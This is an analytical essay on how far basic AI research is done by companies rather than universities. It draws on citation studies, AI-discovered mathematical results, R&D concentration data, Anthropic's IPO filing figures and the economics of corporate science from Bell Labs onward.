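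Epoch AI's list of models leaves out much basic research by design. Epoch AI gives *Scaling scaling laws with board games* as an example of a paper whose models do not qualify. The paper uses small models to study in detail how performance scales, and does not try for record results. Its purpose is similar to that of OpenAI's 2020 scaling study, but it needed far less compute. The list is therefore a poor guide to who finds out why AI systems work, though it is a good record of who builds the important ones.

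### What citations and novelty scores add

Counting papers gives a minor conference paper the same weight as the one that introduced the transformer. The usual correction is to count citations, which favours companies. Färber and Tampakis compared about 72,000 university papers, 3,800 joint papers and 1,500 company papers published in journals and conferences since 2012. Company papers averaged 83.6 citations, joint papers 70, and university papers about a fifth of the company average. The gap seems to be particular to AI, since company papers had no lead in the same comparison for electrical engineering.

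But the averages are misleading because a few papers receive most of the citations. In the sample from five major conferences, the median paper, the one in the middle when ranked by citations, had five citations whether it came from a company or a university. The median joint paper had eight. The average was 80 for companies and 24 for universities, so the difference came from a small number of very highly cited papers, many of them Google's. In the larger set, the company average falls to 41 without Google. Without the three companies that publish most, it falls to 24, not far above the university average of about 17.

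Many of these successes are tools that other people use. Google's language model BERT had more than 15,000 citations in the data, and many of the citing researchers were presumably running BERT or comparing their own models with it. Universities have had similar successes. Dropout, a University of Toronto technique that stops networks from fitting their training data too closely, had almost 20,000 citations.

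Färber and Tampakis conclude that company papers are probably better, assuming they are not much less sound or original than academic ones. Liang and colleagues give a reason to doubt that they are as original. They sorted conference papers from 1995 to 2020 into those by university teams, company teams and mixed teams. Among papers from 2015, those by company teams were 74% more likely than those by university teams to be in the most-cited tenth. But in 2020, the median novelty score for university papers was 2.8 times the median for company papers.

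University teams still scored higher on this measure, which rewards unusual combinations of references, after Liang and colleagues controlled for team size, seniority, year and subfield. But subfield matters more than employer. In their full statistical model, the gap between robotics and language processing is more than twice the gap between university and company teams.

Their examples also show how odd the score can be. One high-scoring paper combined neural networks with Bayesian statistics to handle uncertain labels on chest X-rays. Adam, now one of the most common methods for adjusting a network's parameters during training, is among their examples of highly cited work. Because the score is based on references, a radically new kind of network could easily be rated conventional if its inventors cited the usual machine-learning papers.

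Liang and colleagues' third measure was disruption, which is high when later papers cite a work without also citing what it built on. Company papers scored 42% higher on average than university papers. Liang and colleagues suggest that new architectures may explain this, since researchers stop citing the designs that an architecture replaces. The measure therefore favors one kind of contribution that companies are good at.

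Papers by joint company-university teams seem to have resembled the work of whichever side led them. Those with first and last authors from companies tended to be cited often but score low on novelty, while those with both from universities tended to score higher on novelty but be cited less.

All these scores depend on citations, and company teams cite other company teams more than one would expect. This raises companies' citation counts a little, but it can't explain much of the gap, because companies write too few papers to supply most of the citations. A more serious problem is that citation counts leave out results that companies keep to themselves, as well as the universities' role in training the scientists who found them.

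The novelty figures may also be out of date. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, compared the methods, datasets and other specific items mentioned in university and company papers on language processing from 2000 to 2022. The two sectors grew more alike, especially after big technical changes, and universities became less dominant as a source of knowledge during those changes. If that is true of AI generally, the two kinds of team probably differ less now than they did in 2020.

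Companies working without universities have meanwhile written fewer of the most-cited AI papers. Stanford HAI found that they wrote 17 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2021, 19 of those from 2022 and only six of those from 2024. But Google had authors on seven of the 2024 papers, so at least one of those must have been a joint paper. The 2024 ranking may also change as citations accumulate.

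### Theorems found by company models

During 2026, AI companies produced important results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that none of these measures captures well. The results are basic science done inside AI companies, though not strictly research on AI, and AI models did much of the work that a company would once have hired scientists to do.

The clearest case is 3-SAT, a standard logic problem that asks whether $n$ variables can be set to true or false so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that no method can avoid exponential growth. Formally, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{o(n)}$ steps, where $o(n)$ is any quantity that becomes a vanishing fraction of $n$ as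 $n$ grows.

OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, in papers dated a day apart. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that beats the exponential barrier and also counts the solutions. An internal research version of Claude discovered it, and the proof has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The number of steps is at most

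$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

Dividing the exponent by $n$ leaves $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, up to a constant, which shrinks to zero extremely slowly. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of this general design would beat the best older methods on problems with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables. The observable universe has far fewer atoms than that, so nobody will run the algorithm for profit. The result fits the OECD's definition of basic research better than most of what universities publish on AI.

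Company laboratories such as Bell Labs used to do basic science by hiring scientists and giving them time. Now the work can begin with someone who isn't a specialist. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* described how Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, all of which failed, and Sumner told it to try again. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of Python scripts and checked their results against known zeros. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it improved a long-standing lower bound on the fraction of zeros that obey it.

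Specialists inside the companies also use the models. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture held that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant, then another polynomial map can undo it. Alpöge's map meets this condition but sends the points $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ and $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ to the same place, so no map can undo it. *Frontier models, transparency and trust; a new golden age in research…for some?* (Hammersley, 2026) notes that Alpöge announced the result in a tweet during the football World Cup final instead of posting a preprint. Other mathematicians confirmed it within a day.

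Hammersley argues that researchers at AI companies now have a significant advantage because they can use models that nobody outside has. The work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis supports him, since both companies reached the result first and Anthropic used an internal model. But public models can also do a good deal. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier, had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks (quoted in Willison 2026). In a count by affiliation, Knuth's account of the solution would be credited to a university.

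Bibliographers will have trouble with the company papers too. The website that hosts Anthropic's refutation lists the company as the author and labels the text as mainly AI-generated, with "some parts" understood by humans. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026), a follow-up paper, has "Claude (Anthropic)" in place of a person's name in its reference list. Its authors used OpenAI's Codex to help develop parts of their mathematical arguments. A database would classify that paper by its authors' employers and omit OpenAI's contribution.

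Some of the new results are much closer to practical use. In November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to resist quantum computers. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that an internal Claude model found the results, and that one paper presents a new attack while the other three support the security of certain systems. The work is still mostly theoretical, but banks and governments have an interest in it. The OECD would probably call it oriented basic research.

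Outsiders can build on a published theorem without owning the model that found it, and they have quickly done so. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) proposes returning to an older, weaker hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. Applied to 3-SAT, it holds that no algorithm can cut the exponent from $n$ to $n^{0.99}$, or to any other power of $n$ below one. The new algorithm's exponent is smaller than $n$ only by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of $n$, so the older hypothesis survives and can replace the refuted one for some purposes.

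## Whether AI research has gathered in the most profitable firms

People who worry about companies' role in AI research, and some who welcome it, often describe the research as the work of a few immensely profitable firms. This description combines three claims, any of which can be true without the others: that companies do more of the research than they used to, that a few companies do most of the corporate research, and that those few are the most profitable.

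Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year. Companies write 20 of them at first and 40 a decade later, and the five most active companies write 12 at first and 24 a decade later.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Papers by all companies | 20 | 40 |
| Papers by the top five companies | 12 | 24 |
| Top five's share of the field | 12% | 24% |
| Top five's share of company papers | 60% | 60% |

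The five have doubled their share of the field, but only because companies in general have. Smaller companies also doubled their output, from 8 papers to 16. If the five had written only 16 of the later 40 company papers, their share of the field would still have grown, but their share of company papers would have fallen from 60% to 40%. The table also doesn't show whether the five are profitable. They could be Google and its peers, or five unprofitable start-ups funded by investors.

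### How few firms

The broadest evidence on concentration is about R&D spending. The European Commission's *2025 Industrial Research & Development Investment Scoreboard* covers the 2,000 companies that spend the most on R&D, using figures from their accounts. These companies fund over 90% of the world's business R&D and spent €1,446 billion on it in 2024. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple accounted for around 15% of that, twice their share a decade earlier, according to Science|Business' *Latest industrial R&D scoreboard shows only modest growth in investment*.

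Fifteen per cent is a lot for five firms, but it isn't most of the total, which includes R&D on car engines and cancer drugs as well as AI. The doubling also resembles the one in the worked example. Software companies' share of the world total nearly doubled too, from 13% in 2015 to 25% in 2024. If all five counted as software firms, they would have had about 58% of software R&D at the start and 60% at the end. The real percentages are lower because Apple mainly sells hardware. Still, on this rough estimate, the five grew about as fast as the digital industry.

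Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, studied AI itself, three years before their *Science* article with Thompson. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences, some on AI and some on subjects such as software engineering and mobile computing. Few researchers had expected GPUs to matter as much as they did after Hinton's students won the image-recognition contest of 2012, so Ahmed and Wahed treated the contest as a shock that mostly affected the AI conferences. Using a method called generalised synthetic control, they estimated from the other conferences how many AI papers each kind of organisation would have published without the shock, and subtracted that from the number it did publish.

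| Kind of organisation | Estimated change in papers a year, per AI conference |
|---|---|
| Technology firms in the Fortune Global 500 | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

The technology firms had averaged 23 papers a year per computer science conference, so 44 more is a very large gain. They achieved it partly by publishing more papers on their own and partly by working with universities, mainly elite ones. Ahmed and Wahed compared the words in the papers and found that the large firms concentrated more on deep learning than any group of universities did. Ahmed and Wahed attribute some of the gap to compute. They cite an estimate that training DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million, when Carnegie Mellon's whole robotics laboratory had an annual budget of $90 million.

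The top 50 universities gained nearly as much as the firms, so the study is better evidence that AI research gathered in rich institutions than that it gathered in companies. The estimates may also be too large. After 2012 many computer scientists presumably switched to AI from other subjects, which would have meant fewer papers at the comparison conferences and more at the AI ones, so the method would count each switch twice. AI conferences also grew quickly in those years, so 44 more papers do not necessarily mean a larger share.

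*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) provides the best evidence that a few firms dominate one important kind of research. It compares leading AI companies using 66,175 publications from 2010 to mid-2023. Google and Microsoft had the most papers and citations, while OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind had the most citations per paper. Citations are very uneven among AI start-ups, so OpenAI's record is not a reliable guide to start-ups in general.

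Cottier and colleagues then took the ten largest language models with public documentation and traced each technique used in them to the paper that introduced it. Google's techniques, not counting DeepMind's, appeared most often. OpenAI's appeared about a third as often, followed by Meta's and DeepMind's. Google, OpenAI and Meta together introduced most of the techniques. This is a good measure of basic research because the credit goes to whoever had the idea.

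It credits techniques by affiliation, which can be misleading. For example, it credits Google with layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range. Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton introduced it in 2016. All three were at the University of Toronto, and the link to Google was Hinton's second job at the company. The list also covers only language models that their makers had described publicly by June 2023. Because the comparison is among companies, it cannot show whether the leaders' share of the field was rising.

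The order among the leaders changed. Google trained the largest models for much of the 2010s, and its largest publicly announced training run grew about ten-million-fold in 11 years. But by 2023 OpenAI held the record with GPT-4, which took an estimated $2 \times 10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to train. Anthropic was two years old when it trained Claude 2 with about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, not far behind the $7 \times 10^{24}$ of Google's PaLM 2.

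Hiring of AI workers became more concentrated between 2010 and 2022, but remained less concentrated than hiring of other workers. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a database of about 535 million employment records to follow people who left AI jobs for another listed company based in the same market (the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia). AI jobs were identified by searching titles and descriptions for any of 213 terms. Among companies that hired at least one of these people, the top tenth took 55.8% of them in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. The top tenth's share of other workers stayed near 83%.

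Part of the rise may come simply from more people changing jobs. When few people move, most of the companies that hire anyone hire one or two, so the top tenth cannot hire many more than the rest. When thousands move, a single company can hire 500 of them, and the gap can be much larger.

To find the companies at the centre of this traffic, Li and colleagues used PageRank, the formula with which Google first ranked web pages. Company $i$ gets the score

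$$P_i = \frac{1-\alpha}{N} + \alpha \sum_j P_j\,\frac{w_{ji}}{s_j}$$

where $N$ is the number of companies, $w_{ji}$ is the number of people who moved from company $j$ to company $i$, $s_j$ is the number who left $j$ altogether, and $\alpha$ is 0.85. Each company in effect passes its score to the companies that hire its people, in proportion to how many each takes. A company therefore scores highly if it attracts a large part of those who leave other high scorers.

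On average, 72.6% of US companies in the top tenth by this score were still in it a year later, compared with 90.5% in the network of other workers. In Europe, the figures were 66.9% and 91.0%. So more of the hiring went to a small group of companies, but the companies in that group kept changing.

The 2022 ranking for the United States begins with Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple, the same five as on the Scoreboard. But the top ten also includes JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors, which are not centres of basic AI research, so the keywords evidently pick up many people who apply AI at work. The data also leave out China and every unlisted company, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears.

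### Whether the leaders are the most profitable

"Most profitable" can mean having the highest total profit or the highest profit per dollar of sales or capital. Studies of AI research seldom use either measure. Ahmed and Wahed took their technology firms from the Fortune Global 500, which ranks companies by revenue. Cottier and colleagues chose companies for their highly cited papers and notable models. Akcigit and colleagues, who follow researchers into industry, define incumbent firms by age and size and also use a list of six named companies. Almost any list of leading technology firms will include some very profitable ones, so readers may mistake these results for findings about profit.

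The five companies on the Scoreboard allow a crude check. In their 2024 financial years, Alphabet earned about $100 billion after tax, Apple $94 billion, Microsoft $88 billion, Meta $62 billion and Amazon $59 billion. The European Commission ranks Amazon first for R&D spending, though it earned the least of the five, and Apple fifth, though it earned the second most. Amazon's profit margin was also by far the lowest, at about 9% of sales. Its accounts combine R&D with the cost of running infrastructure, which exaggerates its lead in spending, but Apple's position doesn't depend on that.

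Saudi Aramco, the oil company, earned more that year than any of the five but plays little part in basic AI research. A firm apparently needs both money and a business that AI could improve or threaten. Among firms with such a business, profit size explains little about which ones spend more.

Economists who study "superstar" firms come closer to the question, though they usually use measures other than profit. Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller (2023), in *Patenting with the Stars*, ranked listed US companies from 1940 to 2020 by market value, number of employees, number of patents, citations to those patents, and the patents' value on the stock market, but not by profit. The top 2% by market value held 11.7% of all patents, received 13.3% of patent citations and held 19.9% of "breakthrough" patents, those whose wording resembles later patents much more than earlier ones. Even within the same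 narrow class of technology, the top firms' patents received 8.3% more citations than other firms' patents.

These results make it plausible that highly valued firms produce more than their share of influential inventions, but they cover all technology, and most patents protect applied work. Patents also miss open-source software, which is very important in AI, as Autor and colleagues note. They mention a 2018 study in which Manyika and others did define superstars by profit. Manyika and others compared the top tenth of large firms worldwide by economic profit, meaning profit beyond the return investors need on their capital, with their peers, and found the top firms more digital and more focused on innovation. That study is probably the closest to a direct test, but it isn't about AI research.

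Market value differs from profit because it depends on what investors expect a company to earn later, and the gap can be wide in AI. Li and colleagues found that when a company's score in the hiring network rose by one standard deviation, its market value the next year was about 2.3% higher, allowing for its size, assets and workforce. Its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation were 1.3% higher, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero with much confidence. Companies whose position in the network had suddenly improved also gained about 10% more in value than similar companies whose position had not, but the evidence of higher earnings was inconclusive.

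So investors seem to pay for AI talent well before it produces profits, if it ever does. However, those regressions test whether hiring leads to earnings, while the claim about profitable firms is that earnings lead to hiring. Li and colleagues cite earlier research that found more demand for AI skills among companies with higher market values, more cash and more R&D. Cash is a sign of past profit, but it can also come from investors.

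Defenders of large companies sometimes cite research on concentrated industries, where a few firms make most of the sales and can often charge high prices. ITIF's *Firms in Concentrated Industries Publish 3.5 Times More Research* (2021) takes its headline from a working paper by Ashish Arora and colleagues. Arora and colleagues also report that firms with above-average assets publish over 22 times as often as the rest. ITIF concludes that consolidation is good for science.

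The working paper is about American companies between the two world wars. Large firms then had particular reasons to do science, including the weakness of American universities. The 22-fold gap also compares firms of very different sizes, and a company with 50 times the assets of another could publish 22 times as much while doing less research per dollar of assets. The finding suggests that market power and corporate science can go together, but it is poor evidence about Google in 2026 and doesn't directly measure profits.

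### OpenAI and Anthropic

The two companies that fit the profit claim worst are among the field's leaders. In October 2026 Anthropic published detailed accounts for the first time, as US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported the company's results for the first half of the year, which differ enormously depending on the measure used.

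| Measure, January to June 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Net result | Loss of $80.7 billion |
| Operating result | Loss of $0.7 billion |
| Adjusted operating result, without share-based pay and non-cash donations | Profit of $1.6 billion |
| Cash from operations | Inflow of $3.9 billion |

Most of the net loss, $72.4 billion, is an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, and the notes became worth more as the company's valuation rose. The charge took no cash out of the company. In 2025, a similar charge of $34 billion made up most of a $42 billion loss, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) put the operating loss for that year at more than $8 billion.

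The operating result is the best guide to whether the business pays for itself, because it counts share-based pay, which is a real cost of employing researchers. Anthropic's operating result came close to breaking even in early 2026 and then worsened. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue rose to about $17 billion that quarter, but the company made an operating loss again. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) attributes the loss to computing costs.

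These figures do not separate out what Anthropic spends on basic research. Compute and infrastructure cost it $8.9 billion, or about 55% of revenue, in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). But Anthropic uses compute to serve paying customers as well as to train models and run experiments, so the figure is at most a rough ceiling on its research compute. It also leaves out researchers' pay.

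OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. In *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) say its listing may slip to 2027. They estimated in July that the two companies together were bringing in revenue at a rate of about $100 billion a year. The clearest public sign of OpenAI's losses has come from Microsoft, which owned roughly 27% of the company after the reorganisation of October 2025. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI reduced its profit by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025, which implies that OpenAI lost more than $10 billion in those three months.

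### How far Big Tech's profits pay for them

One argument for the profit claim is that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on other companies' profits, and the evidence partly supports it. Cottier and colleagues say that a partnership with Microsoft, announced in 2019, helped OpenAI scale up so fast. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion before Anthropic's listing, and that Google bought roughly $10 billion of shares at the listing. Amazon then owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%.

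Those sums are a minority of what Anthropic has raised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total at $141 billion before the listing. If the two totals count the same money, Amazon and Google supplied about 29% of it. Large cloud companies supplied a slightly smaller share of the latest large round, $15 billion of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and investment firms led the round. OpenAI raised even more in March, $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to the news site Your AI Reference (2026).

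Anthropic has spent little of the money it has raised. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion left, so it had spent only about $10 billion more than its customers had paid it. Over the company's whole life, customers have probably paid for more of its research than Amazon and Google have. But in 2023 Anthropic had little revenue and no prospect of raising $65 billion from anyone, and early investments by Amazon and Google may have decided whether it could keep competing.

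Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. Together these commitments are about 4.5 times what the two companies have invested in Anthropic. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted $630 billion in compute contracts with all suppliers, 70% of which Anthropic could not cancel. Cloud companies also keep a fee when customers buy Claude through their online marketplaces. These sales produced about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

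Anthropic has also added to its backers' profits. In those nine months Amazon recorded $62.9 billion of gains on private investments, mostly on its Anthropic shares, and Alphabet has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its stake in Anthropic. Both companies would therefore rank higher by 2026 profits, partly because of the increased value of a laboratory that neither runs. A test of whether profits attract AI research would have to exclude these gains.

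Owning shares doesn't let the two companies choose Anthropic's research either, because their shares carry no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company appoints most of the directors. Anthropic does depend on others for chips, and it warns in its final prospectus that cloud providers may put their own computing needs first and may learn things about its operations that help them compete. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she led the US Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

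It makes sense, then, to count Anthropic as a separate laboratory, though Google or Amazon could hurt it badly. The claim that AI research has gathered in the most profitable firms also needs rewording, because the most expensive research goes to companies that can get tens of billions of dollars, and profit from an older business is only one source. Google DeepMind's parent had that profit, while OpenAI and Anthropic persuaded investors, some of them very profitable companies, that profits would come later.

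### Chinese companies

Cottier and colleagues ranked Huawei fourth and Tencent sixth by number of AI publications among the companies they compared, so a list of leading firms that includes only American ones is incomplete even for the years before 2023. Most Chinese companies received far fewer citations per author than Google or Microsoft. The exception was SenseTime, best known for face recognition, with 37 citations per author, compared with 26 at Microsoft and 47 at DeepMind.

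Counts like these probably understate Chinese research. Cottier and colleagues warn that much of it appears outside the journals and conferences they could search, and note that Tencent has received more patents since 2010 than either Microsoft or Google. Poleg's *Companies Publishing the Most AI Research* compares papers from 2021–2025 with those from the previous five years and finds Alphabet and Microsoft still in front, with several Chinese companies catching up quickly. His chart counts papers, not citations, so it cannot show whether the gap in research quality has narrowed too.

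In China, as in the United States, both profitable and unprofitable firms do AI research. Tencent and Alibaba are very profitable and pay for AI research out of their other businesses, as Google does. But Zhipu and MiniMax, two developers of language models, were losing money when they sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026. DeepSeek's early money came from the share-trading profits of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that its founder had also started. High-Flyer would not have appeared in any ranking of technology companies.

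## Why companies pay for basic research and when they stop

Google and OpenAI could have spent all their money on products instead of funding basic research, and read about other people's discoveries for free. The economists Richard Nelson, in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow, in 1962, argued that a firm can keep only part of the benefit from basic research, so firms will do less of it than would be good for society.

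Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that companies underinvest in research because information is hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay. Any buyer can also copy it at almost no cost. Patents only partly solve this. If a company's tests show that a metal resists high heat, collecting the full value of the discovery would mean charging everyone who uses the metal for that reason, every inventor who tests related metals because of the discovery, and everyone who benefits from what those inventors find. The problem is worst for basic research, because its results are mainly useful for further research. Arrow concluded that governments or other bodies that don't answer to profit and loss would have to pay for it.

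In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) recalls that he had at first assumed basic researchers take little interest in practical uses, but his own study of the transistor changed his mind. William Shockley's team at Bell Labs had built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Shockley's attempt to find out why led to new physics and a Nobel Prize. Research like this starts from a company's own technology, so the company is well placed to use the results.

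### Why a firm might pay anyway

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that R&D both produces new knowledge and teaches a firm to recognise and use knowledge that others produce, an ability called absorptive capacity. If outside discoveries are free to read but hard to use, a growing supply of them gives firms a reason to do more research. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019), a history of company and university research, describes DuPont's difficulty using outside discoveries in the 1910s. The company repeatedly failed to make rayon from British patents because it lacked the scientific knowledge to understand them, and it eventually needed a joint venture with Courtauld, a British firm that had the know-how.

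Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1990 that firms pay for basic research because it sometimes produces valuable findings, often by accident, and a firm can profit from having them first. He thought that even without such findings, doing research helps a firm follow what universities discover and choose its applied projects better.

Google's work on distillation, which trains a small model to copy a large one, fits both explanations. A Cornell group had developed the idea by 2006, according to *I, Google* (Yue, 2023), a study of AI researchers with posts in both companies and universities. Nearly a decade later, Hinton and colleagues at Google extended it to neural networks, using the company's speech and image data. Google had a practical reason to want smaller models, which could run on phones, and it employed people who could see how the Cornell idea would be useful.

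Companies may also pay for research because scientists like doing it. Scott Stern tested this in 2004 with job offers to young biologists. Better scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, so Stern compared different offers to the same person. Employers that let scientists publish offered roughly a quarter less. At that rate, a laboratory that would otherwise pay 100 scientists $200,000 each saves about $5 million a year by letting them publish. Stern studied a different field in an earlier decade, so the figure for AI researchers could be quite different.

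Research can also impress outsiders. Drug companies, for example, publish partly to persuade regulators and doctors. But a company may expect investors to react badly. Two IBM scientists shared the 1986 Nobel Prize in Physics for the scanning tunnelling microscope, and IBM's former research director, Ralph Gomory, told Arora and colleagues that the company had played the invention down to investors because it feared its share price would fall.

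### When rivals gain too much

None of these reasons allows for the damage that a competitor can do with a firm's discoveries. In Arrow's account the firm merely fails to collect some of the benefit. But if a rival turns the firm's paper into a better product, the firm loses sales as well. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, treat this loss as a cost of doing research, like salaries or equipment. A firm gains from a project if

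$$\text{own gain} + \text{hiring benefit} > \text{cost} + \text{loss to rivals}$$

This section adds the hiring benefit to their account to make room for Stern's finding. Suppose a project costs 100 and earns the firm 130 through better products. It looks profitable, but rivals who read the results take 50 of the firm's profits.

| | Own gain | Hiring benefit | Cost | Loss to rivals | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
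| Products only | 130 | 0 | 100 | 50 | −20 |
| With a hiring benefit | 130 | 25 | 100 | 50 | +5 |
| Everyone uses the results more | 145 | 25 | 100 | 75 | −5 |

In the last row, the firm stops doing the research even though it has become more useful to the firm, because it has become even more useful to rivals. The calculation also leaves out everyone other than the firm and its rivals. If hospitals gain 200 from the same paper, the firm has no reason to count that gain.

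To test this account, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer followed 3,807 listed American manufacturers, which published about 800,000 scientific papers, from 1980 to 2015. They measured a firm's use of its own research by how often its patents cited its papers. For rivals' use, they counted citations from other firms' patents, giving more weight to firms that sold in the same markets. Firms whose own patents cited their papers went on to publish more and had higher market values. Firms whose papers rivals used more published less and had lower market values.

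Companies in a promising field all publish more, patent more and are worth more, which hides the harm that rivals do. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer therefore used differences in R&D tax credits, which make research cheaper for rivals without making the field more promising. The estimated effect of rivals' citations on publishing then roughly doubled. A firm needed about two more citations from its own patents to make up for three from close competitors. The researchers don't claim to have proved cause and effect, but the version published in 2021 reaches the same conclusion about the two opposing forces.

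A firm can't easily avoid helping other companies by choosing research that only it can use. Papers that a company's own patents cited drew an average of 1.1 citations from other companies' patents, compared with 0.1 for papers that its own patents didn't cite. The usual example is Xerox. In the 1970s its Palo Alto laboratory, PARC, created a personal computer with a graphical interface, which Apple and Microsoft turned into products. But Xerox made good money from the laser printer, which was close to its copying business, and for a time this repaid its investment in PARC.

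### Light bulbs and telephones

In 1885 the head of the American Bell Telephone Company's patent department was sure that employing professional inventors would never be profitable. Companies bought inventions instead. By the 1930s many ran their own laboratories, and a few did science good enough for a university. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2022) studied 466 American firms that held patents between the wars. Two-thirds of the firms had a laboratory and 43% published scientific papers, though the top 8% of publishing firms wrote three-quarters of the papers. ITIF bases its claim that concentrated industries publish more on this study.

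The firms that invested in science were mostly large, with few competitors, so they could expect to keep much of the benefit. They also tended to depend on sciences in which American universities lagged behind Europe's. General Electric's light bulbs, for example, kept turning black inside, and trial and error had stopped helping. Irving Langmuir, a chemist with a doctorate from Göttingen, found that the tungsten filament was evaporating and that a better vacuum would not help, so he filled the bulb with inert gas. His work on the chemistry of surfaces later won him a Nobel Prize.

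That pattern doesn't fit well with the idea of absorptive capacity. If firms did research mainly to use what universities discovered, we would expect them to have done more of it where American universities were strong, unless they were absorbing European science, as Langmuir's training suggests some did. The interwar evidence is correlational, but it makes it likely that companies did much of their science because they couldn't get it elsewhere.

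Bell Labs had the most favourable conditions. Its owner, AT&T, held a monopoly on most American telephone service, and regulators let it charge enough to cover its costs, including research. AT&T faced little competition in its main business, which was broad enough to use discoveries in physics, chemistry or mathematics. In the late 1960s the laboratory employed 15,000 people, about 1,200 of them with doctorates. Fourteen of its alumni have won Nobel Prizes.

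Arrow would have expected a monopoly to be less eager to invent. A monopolist that earns 100 a year and would earn 130 with an invention gains 30 from it, while an outsider who could charge for the same invention might collect up to 130. Arrow conceded only that a monopolist may be able to keep more of what an invention is worth. At Bell Labs, that advantage and the income that regulators protected seem to have outweighed the smaller gain.

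To settle a government antitrust suit, AT&T agreed in 1956 to license all 7,820 of its existing patents free to American firms. Martin Watzinger and others estimate that this increased later inventions building on the patents by 14%, according to the history by Arora and colleagues. The increase came from outside telecommunications, where AT&T had little to lose, and mostly from small, young companies, some of which built the semiconductor industry.

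### The decline after about 1980

The conditions that had favoured company science weakened in the last quarter of the twentieth century. AT&T lost its local telephone companies in 1984 and passed Bell Labs to a new company, Lucent, in 1996. Lucent published 47% fewer papers a year in the 2000s than in the 1990s. In the 1960s, DuPont's chemists had published more in the leading American chemistry journal than MIT and Caltech combined, but the company closed its central laboratory in 2016. Arora and colleagues present several signs that the change was widespread.

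| Measure, United States | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Basic and applied research as a share of business R&D | about 30% in 1985 | under 20% in 2015 |
| Large R&D-performing listed firms that published at least one paper | 91.5% in 1980 | 73.6% in 2015 |
| Fortune 500 firms' share of the R&D 100 innovation awards | 41% in 1971 | 6% in 2006 |
| Doctorate holders in General Electric's research laboratory | 1,649 in 1979 | 475 in 1998 |

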